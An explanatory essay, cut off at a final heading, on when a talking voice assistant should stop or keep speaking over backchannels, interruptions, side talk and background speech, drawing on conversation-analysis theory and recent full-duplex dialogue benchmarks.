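# When a talking voice assistant should stop and when it should go on: listener feedback, side talk and background speech

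## Four kinds of speech over a talking assistant

Suppose a voice assistant, a program that answers spoken requests aloud, is reading a pancake recipe to a cook. While it talks, its microphone picks up four kinds of speech. The cook murmurs "mm-hm", later says "wait, I have no eggs", and then calls over her shoulder, "Tom, shut the door". Throughout, a radio presenter in the next room is reading the traffic news.

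Each of these is an overlap, any stretch in which someone's speech reaches the system while the system is talking. The "mm-hm" is a backchannel, a short listener response that shows attention without asking for a turn. "Wait, I have no eggs" is an interruption because the cook is speaking to the assistant and wants it to stop. Engineers also call this barge-in. "Tom, shut the door" is side talk, in which the user's addressee (the person or system an utterance is meant for) is another person. The radio is background speech, which comes from a device or from someone other than the user and isn't directed at the assistant.

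The four kinds of speech can be sorted by whether it is meant for the assistant and whether the speaker wants the floor, which is the right to be the one talking at that moment. A system yields when it stops talking and gives up the floor, and it holds when it keeps talking through the overlap. The cook with no eggs wants the assistant to yield, but it can hold when she says "mm-hm."

The assistant often cannot answer either question from the sound alone. Three of the four utterances come in the same voice through the same microphone, and the same word can belong to different kinds. "Wait" is an interruption if the cook says it to the assistant and side talk if she says it to Tom. "Okay" in the middle of a long explanation is usually a backchannel, but right after "shall I add eggs to your shopping list?" it is an answer.

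People also interrupt for many reasons, and some interruptions are cooperative. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) lists correcting an error, redirecting the conversation and supplying information early as typical reasons. For *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had actors record scripted conversations with five types of interruption: a follow-up question, a disagreement, a request to repeat something, a change of subject and a request for silence. A caller may also cut in to save time. In one of the simulated customer service calls in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the caller says "Jigsaw first" while the agent is still finishing the question "Which would you like to do first?"

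### Hearing while speaking

An assistant that ignores its microphone while it is speaking doesn't have to decide whether to stop or go on. Engineers call such a system half-duplex, because it either sends or receives, like a walkie-talkie. The cook's "mm-hm" doesn't interrupt it, but neither does her "wait", so she has to hear the instructions for beating the eggs before she can say that she has no eggs. Leaving the microphone open during playback lets her interrupt, but it also picks up Tom, the radio and every "mm-hm", so the system has to tell these kinds of speech apart.

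Developers have two main ways of building a system with an open microphone. The older is the cascade, a chain of separate programs in which a speech recogniser turns the user's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), ChatGPT's original voice mode worked this way, which made responses slow and lost information between one model and the next. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents that negotiate freight rates, points out that a team can choose, measure and replace each stage separately. But the delays add up, and the chain needs another component to judge when the other person has finished. Overlapping speech causes a further problem, because the language model may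 have finished writing its reply while the synthesiser is still reading it out. If the user says "mm-hm" at that point and the system doesn't filter it out, the system stops the playback and passes "mm-hm" to the language model as the user's next turn. The model, which works on turns of text, then writes a new reply to it.

A full-duplex model is a single speech model that processes incoming audio while it produces its own speech. OpenAI released one, GPT-Live, in July 2026, and describes it as choosing many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* stresses that one model reasons over incoming and outgoing audio together. Such a model can hear "mm-hm" and keep talking, because the sound does not have to be converted into a text message that requires a reply. However, as Popoca Moran and colleagues note,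 developers cannot observe or tune the stages inside the model as they can in a cascade. Models such as ChatGPT's earlier Advanced Voice Mode fall between the two designs, since they took in and produced audio within one model but still worked in discrete turns.

The label "full-duplex" is less reliable than this suggests. In *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count more than a dozen recent systems that claim it, and some of these are chains of separate modules with a controller that stops the assistant's speech when it detects an interruption. Google Duplex, the program that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant in a 2018 demonstration, was also a chain of modules. A single-model design doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Lu and colleagues find that many architectures do less in practice than they could in principle, and that what they do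 depends heavily on the kinds of overlapping speech in their training data.

### The usual defaults

People who build and test these systems mostly agree on what should happen in the kitchen.

| Speech over the assistant | Kind of overlap | For the assistant? | Claims the floor? | Usual default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mm-hm" | Backchannel | Yes | No | Talk on |
| "wait, I have no eggs" | Interruption | Yes | Yes | Stop and answer |
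| "Tom, shut the door" | Side talk | No | No | Do not answer; talk on (partly disputed) |
| Radio presenter | Background speech | No | No | Do not answer; talk on (partly disputed) |

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of these norms. The test plays recorded speech to an assistant in the middle of its reply. After an interruption, the assistant should respond to what the user said. After listener feedback (a backchannel), side talk (for example, "Hey Grandma, I'm fine. Don't worry.") or background speech, it should resume what it was saying. Stop latency, the time from the start of the overlapping speech until the assistant falls silent, should be short for an interruption and as long as possible for the other three. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), which runs a new model through the same test, describes the aim in those three cases as stopping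 "late, if at all". The reasoning is that a backchannel encourages the speaker to go on, and speech meant for someone else needs no response from the assistant.

Even the two undisputed rows have exceptions. A user who says "stop" wants silence, so the assistant should stop but not answer. *Prompting GPT-Live*, OpenAI's guide for developers, has a sample instruction for this case, in which the assistant breaks off mid-sentence without even an acknowledgement. The guide also suggests that developers may want the assistant to wait for a listening cue before it continues, which would suit reading a recipe aloud. If the assistant pauses after each step, the cook's "mm-hm" means "done, next", and an assistant that went on without waiting for it would leave her behind.

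A system that is right to keep talking may still need to change what it says. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which the listener's short response should lead the system to keep the floor but shorten or simplify what it is saying. For example, someone who already knows how to sift flour might say a brisk "yeah, yeah." The models tested usually kept talking in these cases, at rates of 85.4% and 88.9%. But of the replies that continued, only 4.5% became shorter when they should have, and only 5.7% became simpler. When the system should have carried on as before, 73.3% of the replies that continued did so properly. A test that checks only whether the voice continued would miss these failures.

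The defaults for side talk and background speech are on weaker ground, for several reasons.

Researchers disagree about whether the assistant may ask if speech was meant for it. Lin and colleagues accept a brief check, such as "was that for me?", after side talk or background speech. Wang and colleagues, whose test builds on theirs, require the assistant to resume if the user turns to someone else or another person speaks up after the user's question. The stricter rule keeps an assistant from asking about every sentence on the radio, but the looser one seems fairer when a person in the room could not tell whom the speech was for.

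Some side talk also gives the assistant a good reason to stop. In another moment from the simulated call about the jigsaw, the caller says "Give me a moment" to somebody near the phone. The agent stops talking and then replies "Sure, take your time." Ray and colleagues count this as a mistake, and they score stopping and replying as separate errors. Under a strict reading of the norm they are right, since the caller was not talking to the agent. Yet a human clerk who heard those words would very likely pause too, and the caller, who cannot follow two conversations at once, would probably be glad of it. The rule against answering side talk is therefore fairly safe, but the rule that the assistant should keep talking through it has obvious exceptions.

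Finally, the default for background speech assumes that the assistant has one user. *Duplex-MPE* (2026) tests conversations among several people, in which every speaker can contribute and the assistant is one of several possible addressees. If Tom calls from the doorway "use a banana instead, how much do we need?", he is talking to the assistant, even though the cook was the one who asked for the recipe. An assistant that filtered out every voice except the cook's would not answer him.

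### False stops and missed interruptions

A system can make two mistakes when it hears speech while talking. It can stop for speech that was not meant to interrupt it (a false stop), or keep talking when the user wanted it to stop (a missed interruption).

When an assistant stops by mistake, the listener loses time and often the rest of the sentence. Popoca Moran and colleagues played "ajá" and similar Spanish backchannels over three phone agents. Two of the agents were cascades, which nearly always stopped on their default settings. After stopping, one was typically silent for 2.1 seconds and the other for 3.3 seconds, and they then more often said something else than finished the sentence. Listeners who find that every "mm-hm" interrupts the explanation also have a reason to stop saying it, which is an odd way to listen.

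When the assistant misses an interruption, the user loses control. The cook hears how to separate eggs she does not have, repeats herself, then raises her voice. If the assistant has misunderstood something, it keeps building on the mistake. Lin and colleagues single out in-car navigation as a setting where yielding quickly matters for safety. A driver who says "wait, that road's closed", for example, needs the assistant to change its directions immediately.

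The cutoff between a slow stop and a missed interruption is set by convention. Ray and colleagues give the agent two seconds to fall silent after the caller cuts in, and count anything longer as a failure to yield. An agent speaking at an ordinary pace says about five words in that time, so it can pass and still seem not to have heard the caller.

An assistant can catch every interruption by stopping at every voice, or avoid all false stops by never stopping. A low rate of one error therefore means little without the rate of the other. Which error matters more depends on the task. Most people would put up with some needless pauses in driving directions, but an assistant reading out a recipe in a noisy kitchen is close to useless if it stops whenever the radio is on.

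### Falling silent, answering and acting

The assistant can make separate mistakes after the overlap. In the "Tom, shut the door" example, it may fall silent in the middle of a step. It may go further and tell the cook that it can't shut doors. If the household has connected it to a smart lock, it may even lock Tom out.

Stopping for speech that needs no reply and answering that speech are different faults, and a system can commit the first without the second. An assistant that pauses at "mm-hm" and then continues its sentence has only stopped. Lin and colleagues record what a system says after an overlap separately from how fast it stopped, so they would count this assistant as having resumed. Dong and colleagues likewise score the immediate reaction separately from what follows. An unneeded pause wastes a few seconds, but a wrong answer does more harm because it takes the conversation off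 its subject and leaves a turn in the record that later replies will build on. In a cascade, the first fault easily leads to the second, since the speech that stopped the playback is also the text that the language model receives next.

Acting on the wrong speech is the most serious of these faults because its effects outlast the conversation. In the freight negotiations, an "ok" or a "sí, sí" spoken over the agent led it to register an agreement in 5 of 30 calls with the cascades and in none of 15 with GPT-Live. The numbers are small, but someone would have to phone back to undo such a mistake.

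It also needs a different safeguard. Better judgement about when to stop talking reduces the risk, but OpenAI makes the developer's application responsible for checking permissions and required confirmations before any action runs, however the voice model interpreted the conversation. Stopping the speech doesn't stop an action either. In GPT-Live, a second model does longer tasks in the background and keeps working when the speech stops. If a user says "stop talking" while the assistant is changing her booking, the assistant goes silent, but the change goes ahead unless she also asks to cancel it.

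## Why "uh-huh" leaves the speaker talking: the theory of listener feedback

The rule that an assistant should keep talking through "mm-hm" comes from how people treat such sounds in conversation. Their usual name, "back channel", comes from Yngve's *On getting a word in edgewise* (1970). Yngve describes both people in a conversation as speaking and listening the whole time. One has the turn, and the other sends short messages such as "yes" and "uh-huh" over the back channel without taking the turn.

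The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff notes in *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982) that Yngve's category of listener feedback also included much longer stretches of talk than "uh-huh", and that later researchers added requests for clarification and endings that the listener supplies for the speaker's sentence. An assistant that kept talking through everything in this category would talk over a question like "which bowl?". Deciding when it should keep talking requires a narrower account of what a listener does with "uh-huh", and that account starts from the rules by which people take turns.

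### Who may speak next

Schegloff worked in conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies recordings of everyday talk and transcribes them down to the breaths. The field's best-known model of turn-taking is in Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. A speaker builds a turn out of units, which may be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or one word. Listeners can usually tell while a unit is under way roughly how it will end. The end of a unit is a "transition-relevance place", a point where the floor can change hands. Three rules apply there, in this order:

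1. If the speaker has picked the next speaker, for instance by asking someone a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak, and nobody else has.
2. If the speaker has picked no one, anybody may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on, but does not have to.

If the speaker goes on, the same rules apply at the end of each new unit until someone else takes over.

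Under these rules, a speaker has a right to only one unit at a time. Someone reading out a twelve-sentence recipe passes eleven points where the listener is entitled to take over, and reaches the end only because the listener lets each one go by.

The rules also explain why overlap is common in conversation but short. The first to start gets the turn, so listeners start as early as they can, aiming for the ending they predict. If the speaker stretches the last syllable or adds a word, the two overlap. In one of the transcripts, a speaker asks "you been down here before, haven't you", and the listener says "yeah" during "haven't you", because the question was already complete without it. Users will often overlap with an assistant in the same way. A user who starts during its last word has usually just timed her turn well, and the overlap is harmless as long as the assistant doesn't start another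 sentence.

### What a listener declines by saying "uh-huh"

If a listener can start speaking at the end of every unit of talk, long turns need explaining. Schegloff argues that speaker and listener achieve them together. In one of his examples, a caller to a radio phone-in says she wants to ask the host something, then tells a long story about a taxi that drove past her while she stood waving on a street corner. At nearly every point where the host could come in, he says "mm hm" or "right". When she asks "is he not supposed to stop for me?", he answers "If he is on duty".

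Schegloff calls such an "mm hm" a continuer. The listener uses it to pass up a chance to take a full turn, and to show that he knows the speaker is partway through a longer piece of talk. Silence would also let the speaker go on, but it would not show that the listener knows this. This account is more specific than the older idea that "uh-huh" signals attention. Almost any reply shows attention, and so does looking at the speaker, so attention can't explain why people choose this sound at this point.

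After any unit of talk, a listener can say "huh?", "what?" or "who?" to get the speaker to fix a problem of hearing or understanding, which conversation analysts call initiating repair. A listener who says "uh-huh" also passes up that chance, so the speaker infers that there was no problem. The speaker often infers agreement as well. Schegloff's explanation is that people tend to lead up to a disagreement with a "what?" or a "huh?", so when neither comes, the speaker assumes that no disagreement is coming.

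"Uh-huh" is good evidence about who should talk next but poor evidence about what the listener accepts. A listener who says it has passed up the turn at that moment. She has only claimed to understand, and may object or ask "wait, which one?" two sentences later. Jefferson (2007), in *Abdicated Other Correction*, describes listeners who noticed a speaker's mistake, knew the right word, and held back so that the speaker could find it himself. It would have been wrong to take their restraint for agreement.

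### The argument for talking on

The case for holding through a backchannel can now be put in four steps.

1. At the end of a unit, the listener may take the floor.
2. A listener who says only "uh-huh" there has shown that she doesn't want it.
3. Nobody else has claimed it, so the speaker is free to go on.
4. The listener has also shown that she expects more. If the speaker stops, the floor is left with nobody, and one of the two has to get the talk going again. Usually that will be the listener, who has just declined to speak.

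*Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (Schegloff, 2000) studies how people resolve simultaneous talk. When two people are competing for the floor, the obvious solution is for one of them to stop. For the conversation itself, it doesn't matter which one stops, because the other is left talking. But when the overlapping speech is a continuer such as "uh-huh", only the original speaker is claiming the floor, so if that speaker stops, nobody is left claiming it.

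Schegloff therefore counts continuers among four kinds of overlap that people do not normally treat as a problem. The others are starting to speak during the speaker's last word, saying something the speaker has in effect invited, and doing things in chorus, such as laughing or congratulating. A speaker who hunts for a name, for example, invites the listener to offer it. An assistant could meet all of these. A cook who finishes the assistant's sentence ("and a pinch of..." "salt") or laughs at its joke is not trying to take over, though neither response is on any list of backchannels.

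Schegloff's exemption excludes the small words a listener uses to signal that she is about to speak. It also holds only "in the first instance", so the people involved may still treat a normally harmless overlap as a problem on a particular occasion.

Of the four steps, the second and fourth are the most likely to go wrong. The second requires hearing correctly that the sound was a continuer, and the fourth requires that the speaker have more to say. One of the phone-in callers tells the host about a judge who declared a contract void, and the host says "mm hm". But the caller had finished, so he has to add that he meant this could help a woman who had called earlier. The host's "mm hm" was a proper continuer, but it was a mistake because the story was over. Similarly, if a user says "uh-huh" after the last step of a recipe, the assistant has no more steps to give. It should make clear, as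 the caller did, that it has finished.

The third step allows speakers to go on but doesn't require them to. Stopping is a fault when the listener expects the rest. That expectation is strong when the speaker has announced something longer ("there are four steps") and weak after a remark that could stand by itself.

### "Uh-huh", "oh wow" and "yeah"

The theory so far treats short responses as a single category. Two finer distinctions are useful for an assistant that has to decide what to do in the next half second.

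Goodwin (1986), in *Between and within*, separates continuers, such as "uh huh", from assessments, which are brief reactions to the content of what the speaker has said, such as "oh wow" or "oh God". Speakers respond to the two differently and time their responses precisely. In one recording, Hyla is telling Nancy about a girl. Nancy's "uh huh" begins on the last syllable of one unit of Hyla's talk, and Hyla starts the next unit a syllable later, while Nancy is still saying "uh huh". When Nancy says "oh wow" a moment later, Hyla takes a breath that ends exactly when the "oh wow" does before she goes on. In another example, Hyla has reached a possible end of her sentence when she hears Nancy's "oh". She adds "for the play" so that Nancy's "wow" falls within that sentence instead of overlapping the start of the next one.

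In Goodwin's account, a listener who says "uh huh" treats what they have heard as a step towards something else, so the speaker can go straight on. "Oh wow" responds to one particular thing and would be out of place over whatever comes next. His evidence is close readings, nearly all of the same two speakers, so it shows that people can and do make this distinction but not how regularly. The distinction complicates the idea of holding, because Hyla keeps the floor through both kinds of response but briefly stops making new sentences for the "oh wow" kind. An assistant that copied her would pause at the end of its sentence when the cook says "oh, lovely", and would score worse on any measure that rewards falling silent as late as possible.

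The other distinction is between "mm hm" and "yeah". *When Phonation Matters* reports that Jefferson proposed in 1984 that "mm hm" and "uh huh" mark "passive recipiency", meaning that the listener is content to keep listening, while "yeah" marks "imminent speakership", meaning that the listener is more likely to be about to take a turn. Drummond and Hopper (1993) tested the proposal in *Back Channels Revisited* by looking at what followed each word, and the results supported it. In the same journal issue, Zimmerman (1993) objected to the method in *Acknowledgement tokens and speakership incipiency revisited*. He argued that one has to look at where each word falls in the longer turn that the two people are building together before counting such words.

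Both sides of that dispute are useful for designing a voice assistant. If "yeah" leads into a turn more often than "mm hm" does, the assistant should listen more closely for another word after "yeah". But a tendency across many conversations doesn't settle what a listener means by a particular "yeah". *Annotation of Communicative Functions of Short Feedback Tokens in Switchboard*, which annotated 1,627 such words, likewise found "yeah" ambiguous without its intonation.

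The list of possible continuers is open-ended. *Is "no" an acknowledgment token?* (Jefferson, 2002) reports that British speakers use even "no" as an ordinary continuer, while Americans use it only selectively, to show that they side with the speaker. An assistant that stops whenever it hears "no" would stop needlessly in many British conversations.

### When a short word claims the floor

The harder cases for the argument are those in which a word from the usual list of backchannels does something else.

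"Okay, okay" often means "enough". The word itself doesn't show this, but the way people use such words gives hints. Schegloff observes that a listener who gives the same response four or five times running may be showing that she is losing interest, and that interested listeners tend to vary their responses. Jefferson's *Caveat speaker* (1993) describes a related habit, in which a listener acknowledges what the speaker has said just before moving on to a subject of her own. An assistant that treats each "okay" as a signal to continue will misread both habits, and will be most confident that it should go on when the user is most bored.

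A "yeah?" can be a question. If the assistant tells the cook to bake the pancakes for ninety minutes and she says "yeah?" in a doubtful voice, she is asking whether that can be right. She is taking the chance for repair that a continuer passes up, so the assistant should stop and check. "Uh-huh" and "huh?" also sound similar but call for opposite responses. Rising pitch alone doesn't distinguish a question from a continuer. The phone-in host twice says "right?" with a rise during the taxi story, and the caller correctly carries on.

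A short word like "yes" most often stops being a continuer when it answers a question. A radio host says "mm hm" through a caller's story about a letter to the governor, then says "yes" when she asks whether she will get a reply. During the story, "yes" would also have been a continuer. After the question it is a full turn, because the first turn-taking rule gives him the right and the duty to speak. The question can also be just a name. Speakers who aren't sure that the listener knows a person will say the name with a slight rise and wait for a sign. One woman in Schegloff's data tries "the Fords?", then "Mrs Holmes Ford?", then "the cellist?" before she gets an "oh yes". An "uh-huh" in that position means "I know who you mean". The speaker still keeps the floor, but without the "uh-huh" she would have to try again.

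Schegloff therefore wants to decide case by case whether "uh-huh" counts as a turn, by looking at what came just before. People competing for the floor do not treat it as a turn, but when the speaker has just made a slip, it is very much like one, because the listener has let the slip stand.

### One "ok" in three places

A price offer makes the point about what came before concrete. Suppose a removal firm's voice agent is on the phone with a customer and says:

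"We can move the piano on Thursday, for four hundred dollars, plus sixty for the stairs. Shall I book it?"

The customer says "ok" once, in the same tone of voice, and the only thing that varies is when.

If he says it after "Thursday", the sentence is unfinished and he hasn't heard a price, so he can't be agreeing to one. He may mean that Thursday suits him, or only that he is following. The agent should keep talking without a pause, and it may note that he didn't object to the day.

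After "four hundred dollars", the same "ok" is ambiguous. The customer could mean "I've got that, go on", or he could think he has heard the whole offer and be accepting four hundred dollars when the firm wants four hundred and sixty. The agent should keep talking in both cases, and in the second it is urgent, because the customer needs to hear about the stairs before he hangs up. The agent must not treat the deal as closed. To be careful, it can stress the sixty or repeat the total.

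After "Shall I book it?" the customer has heard everything and it is his turn to speak, so "ok" means yes. If the agent treated this "ok" as a backchannel and kept waiting for an answer, the customer would wonder whether the line had gone dead.

The sound is identical each time, so a detector that examined only the sound would get at least one of these wrong. The meaning depends on which words the customer has heard when he speaks. A cascade easily loses track of this because it generates text faster than it speaks. If the system records an "ok" spoken at "Thursday" after the full text of the offer, the transcript shows a question followed by an acceptance, though the customer had heard neither the price nor the question. A delay on the phone line can cause a smaller error of the same kind, because an "ok" meant for "Thursday" may arrive while the system is playing "four hundred dollars".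 Such errors can cost money, as they did when agents in the freight negotiations took an "ok" for consent.

An "ok" can be ambiguous even when the agent knows exactly how much it had said when the customer spoke. People predict where a unit of speech will end, so the customer may start his "ok" during "Shall I b-". He could be acknowledging the sixty dollars or answering a question he saw coming. A human clerk would probably ask "So that's a yes?", and an agent about to charge someone can do the same.

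### Talking on and taking notice

The theory therefore supports talking through a backchannel such as "uh-huh" if the assistant has more to say, the user had some way of knowing that, the assistant hasn't just asked her anything, and she says nothing further. An assistant can mostly check these conditions. Any decision to keep talking is provisional, though, because "yeah" and "yeah, but I have no eggs" begin with the same sound. A speaker can continue through the "yeah" and stop at the "but".

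Human speakers usually take account of the listener as well as talking through feedback. Schegloff describes an extreme in which a speaker delivers a prepared text with little regard for the listener, which he thinks is rare in ordinary conversation but more common in sermons and lectures. A synthesiser reading out a finished reply is close to that extreme. It keeps talking through "mm-hm", as the norm requires, but it would keep talking whatever the listener did.

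People who keep talking after a continuer often change what they say next. The taxi caller acts out her waving ("I want you, I want you") and gets only an "mm hm" where she seems to have hoped for a laugh. She drops the story, tells the host that she is waving her arm in her living room, gets her laugh, and returns to the story. Another caller, in *Third Turn Repair*, says he had "a very good time" in the army's civil affairs branch. The host says "mm hm", and the caller hurries to add that he means nothing lewd. The host didn't ask for the floor or object in either call, but each caller changed what came next because of how the "mm hm" sounded to them at that point.

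Human speakers also leave room for the response. The woman with the letter to the governor says "I wrote a letter", pauses, and continues only after the host says "mm hm". An assistant that waits for a cue after each step of a recipe does the same, and because it leaves a gap, it can also learn something from a missing "mm-hm".

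## Speech meant for someone else: the theory of who is taking part

A listener who says "mm-hm" is talking to the person who has the floor, but the cook who calls "Tom, shut the door" is talking to somebody else. The turn-taking rules don't help much with the cook's remark, because they describe people who are all in the same conversation, and the assistant may only be within earshot of hers with Tom.

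The sociologist Erving Goffman replaces the single listener with several roles in his essay "Footing", first published in 1979 and reprinted in *Forms of Talk* (Goffman, 1981). He objects to the usual picture of talk, in which one person speaks, one person listens and nobody else can hear.

### Participants and overhearers

Goffman distinguishes hearing a conversation from being part of it. A ratified participant is someone the others accept as part of the conversation, even if he isn't paying attention. A bystander can hear or see the conversation but isn't part of it. A bystander who hears some of it by accident is overhearing, and one who tries to hear it is eavesdropping. Goffman thinks conversations normally have bystanders.

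When three or more people take part in a conversation, the speaker often talks to one of them. Goffman calls this person the addressed recipient and the other listeners unaddressed recipients. The speaker expects to hand the turn to the addressed recipient, and often identifies them only by looking at them, though she can also use a name.

The psychologist Herbert Clark uses a similar scheme in *Using language* (1996). In his example, Alan asks Barbara whether she has seen his dog, while Connie is part of the conversation and Damon stands nearby. Barbara is the addressee. Connie is a "side participant", so Alan has to make sure that she can follow but knows she isn't the one who should answer. Damon is an overhearer, with no rights or responsibilities in the conversation, and Alan may word the question so that Damon can't understand it.

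In *Hearers and speech acts*, Clark and Carlson (1982) give the reason for including Connie. They argue that every utterance in a group does two things. When Alan asks Barbara a question, he also informs everyone in the conversation that he is asking it.

Speakers evidently don't assume that someone who merely heard a conversation shares the understanding its participants reached. In an experiment reported in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one person, the director, talked a partner through arranging a set of unusual figures. The directors began with long descriptions and shortened them as the two came to share names for the figures. Each director then did the task with a new partner. If the new partner had been a silent side participant in the first conversation, the director kept using the short names. Otherwise the descriptions became less efficient,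 even when the new partner had heard the first conversation and seen the figures.

### Where side talk and background speech belong

Goffman calls a smaller exchange that people carry on beside a main one "subordinate communication", and classifies it by who takes part. If Tom has just walked in when the cook says "Tom, shut the door", the remark is crossplay, which is between a participant and a bystander. The assistant is briefly a bystander to the exchange between the cook and Tom. If Tom is cooking too and has been asking the assistant questions, the same words are byplay, which is between participants. The assistant is then a side participant, and the cook can expect it to know afterwards that the door is shut.

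Two guests chatting by the fridge are engaged in sideplay, an exchange entirely among bystanders, which is background speech to the assistant. The radio presenter produces a different kind of background speech. As Goffman notes, broadcasters try to sound as though they are speaking to a single listener, but they only simulate a conversation. When the presenter asks "are you paying too much for car insurance?", "you" does not refer to anyone in the kitchen, and the presenter could not hear a reply.

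The cook may mutter "now where's that whisk" to nobody, a common kind of kitchen speech that fits none of the four kinds of overlap. Goffman says that people who make such remarks, or cry "Oops!", want to be overheard but aren't asking anyone for a particular reply. *Duplex-MPE*, the test with several people in the room, includes thinking aloud among the turns that call for silence.

### What an unaddressed hearer may do

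Goffman derives much of bystanders' etiquette from one principle, that they should help maintain the fiction that they aren't there. They show no interest, move away if they can, and warn people who don't realise they can be heard. They still learn a good deal, such as who is talking to whom and in what mood, and nobody blames them for it.

People notice when someone breaks these rules. A contributor to the website Deliberately Considered recalls giving an interview to a Swedish newspaper while an imam sat nearby, listening and sometimes nodding or smiling. The contributor felt unable to object without being rude. Then the imam began answering the journalist's questions himself.

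An assistant should therefore not answer or act on speech that the speaker addressed to someone else. One reason is that by addressing Tom, the cook has picked him to respond, so an assistant that replies takes a turn that she gave to him, which is the imam's offence. Another is that speakers fit their words to the addressee, and Clark points out that an overhearer can't count on being able to interpret them. "Turn it up to two hundred" may refer to the oven, or to an electric pan that Tom is holding. An assistant connected to the oven would have to guess which, so acting on overheard speech is worse than answering it.

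The norm doesn't require the assistant to forget what it heard, but two recent tests seem to differ on whether it should use that information. *DuplexLedger* (2026) tests whether speech agents keep an accurate record of a task. In some of its conversations, the user turns to a bystander and they say things that would fit the task but aren't meant for the assistant. The model should neither respond to these remarks nor add them to the record. In *Duplex-MPE*, by contrast, what people say to each other can include facts that the assistant needs for a later answer.

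How an assistant should treat a remark meant for someone else depends on whether it is an overhearer or a side participant. Suppose a caller is booking a table for six, and her husband says in the background, "it's seven if your sister comes". The booking agent is an overhearer, so it should keep the booking at six until the caller changes it, though it could sensibly ask "still six?" before confirming. But if a family is planning the dinner with an assistant on the table and someone asks it "so how many is that?", the assistant was a side participant and should have kept count. In both cases the assistant can remember the remark, as long as it doesn't treat it as an instruction.

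### The case for talking on through side talk

None of this determines whether the assistant should keep talking while the cook speaks to Tom. Lin and colleagues say that it should, and developers have adopted both the rule and the test. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), which presents a speech model for voice agents, requires the system to recognise side talk and hold the floor.

The simplest argument for letting the assistant go on is that the user hasn't asked it to stop. She could have said "stop" or "hang on" to it, but she spoke to Tom instead, so nobody has claimed the floor.

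Goffman's account of side talk strengthens the argument. People keep side talk brief, drop their voices or wait for an unimportant moment so that it visibly interferes as little as possible with the main talk. Someone who takes this trouble intends the main talk to continue. If a lecturer stops because a student has whispered to her neighbour, attention shifts to the whisper, which is what the student was trying to avoid. The cook who calls four quick words over her shoulder may feel the same when the assistant falls silent.

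Pausing also interrupts the answer, and someone then has to resume it coherently, which the cascades in the freight negotiations often failed to do. In a house with small children, an assistant that paused at every aside might take half an hour to get through a pancake recipe.

Testing gives another reason to require the assistant to keep talking through side talk. If a test rewarded pausing for side talk, a system that stopped at every sound would pass without recognising side talk at all. Requiring the system to go on shows whether it can tell side talk from an interruption. This is a good reason to write the test that way, but it doesn't show that users prefer an assistant that keeps talking.

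### The case for pausing

The opposing case draws on Clark, who compares a conversation to a piano duet, in which each player's part makes sense only together with the other's. He describes three levels at which speaker and listener work together: the speaker makes sounds and the listener attends to them, the speaker forms words and the listener identifies them, and the speaker means something and the listener understands it. While the cook is talking to Tom, she probably isn't attending to the assistant's voice, so communication fails at the lowest level. The assistant can keep reading the recipe, but she misses any step she doesn't attend to. Speech also fades at once, as Clark notes, so she can't look back at a missed step as she could on a page.

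The argument for talking on through "mm-hm" doesn't apply to side talk either. It relied on the listener showing that she was following and expected more. Side talk shows neither, and is some evidence that she has stopped following.

*Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) describes Charles Goodwin's finding that speakers break off when they can see that their hearer isn't attending. In one example, a speaker stops just after the word "girls" and restarts the sentence in a new form. Hearers start to turn towards the speaker when they hear such a restart, so the speaker gets to say a whole sentence to someone who is listening. In another example, the hearer looks away during "my son", and the speaker regains his attention by changing the phrase to "my oldest son".

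This evidence is limited because the speakers in these examples break off to get the hearer's attention back, whereas a pausing assistant would wait for the hearer to finish with someone else. The speakers also go by the hearer's gaze, but a smart speaker without a camera can't see where the cook is looking, and a cook watching a hot pan wouldn't look at the device anyway. Still, the recordings show that people avoid delivering a sentence to somebody who isn't attending and repair it when they have done so, while an assistant that reads straight on does neither.

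Similarly, Goffman notes that when two groups talk within earshot of each other, they may share the sound space, or one may defer to the other by talking more quietly or even politely ending its conversation. The assistant has more reason to defer during side talk, because the cook is in both conversations and has to hear Tom's answer over the assistant's voice.

### How long the aside lasts

Much of the disagreement disappears once we consider how long the side talk lasts. "Tom, shut the door" takes a little over a second, and the assistant says about three words in that time. The cook loses nothing if those words are "and then gently", but if they are "two hundred grams", she loses the only part of the sentence she needed. If she argues with Tom for three minutes, users in her position won't want the assistant to keep reading the recipe aloud.

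The turn-taking rules suggest a way to handle both, since they entitle a speaker to only one unit of talk at a time. An assistant could finish its current sentence and then check whether the user is still talking to someone else. If she has stopped, it carries on without her noticing the check; otherwise, it doesn't begin the next sentence. This respects the arguments for holding during the aside and for pausing after it. It works less well when the assistant's sentences are long, and someone who has to listen for a crying baby will want silence sooner.

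Unlike side talk, background speech is not a reason for the assistant to pause, because the user is usually still listening. A cook with the radio on hears the presenter and the assistant together and has already decided which one to follow. Pausing wouldn't help her, and the radio would keep going. If the noise covers the assistant's words, the assistant should speak louder.

The exception is background speech meant for the user. When Tom comes in and asks her "have you seen my keys?", his question is background speech by definition, because he is neither the user nor talking to the assistant. But she now has a duty to answer him, and her side talk will follow within a second. For an assistant, whose voice it hears therefore matters less than whether the user's attention is likely to shift, and a voice speaking to the user shifts it far more than a voice from a loudspeaker.

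### Between stopping and talking on

Assistants also have responses that fall between reading on and abandoning the answer.

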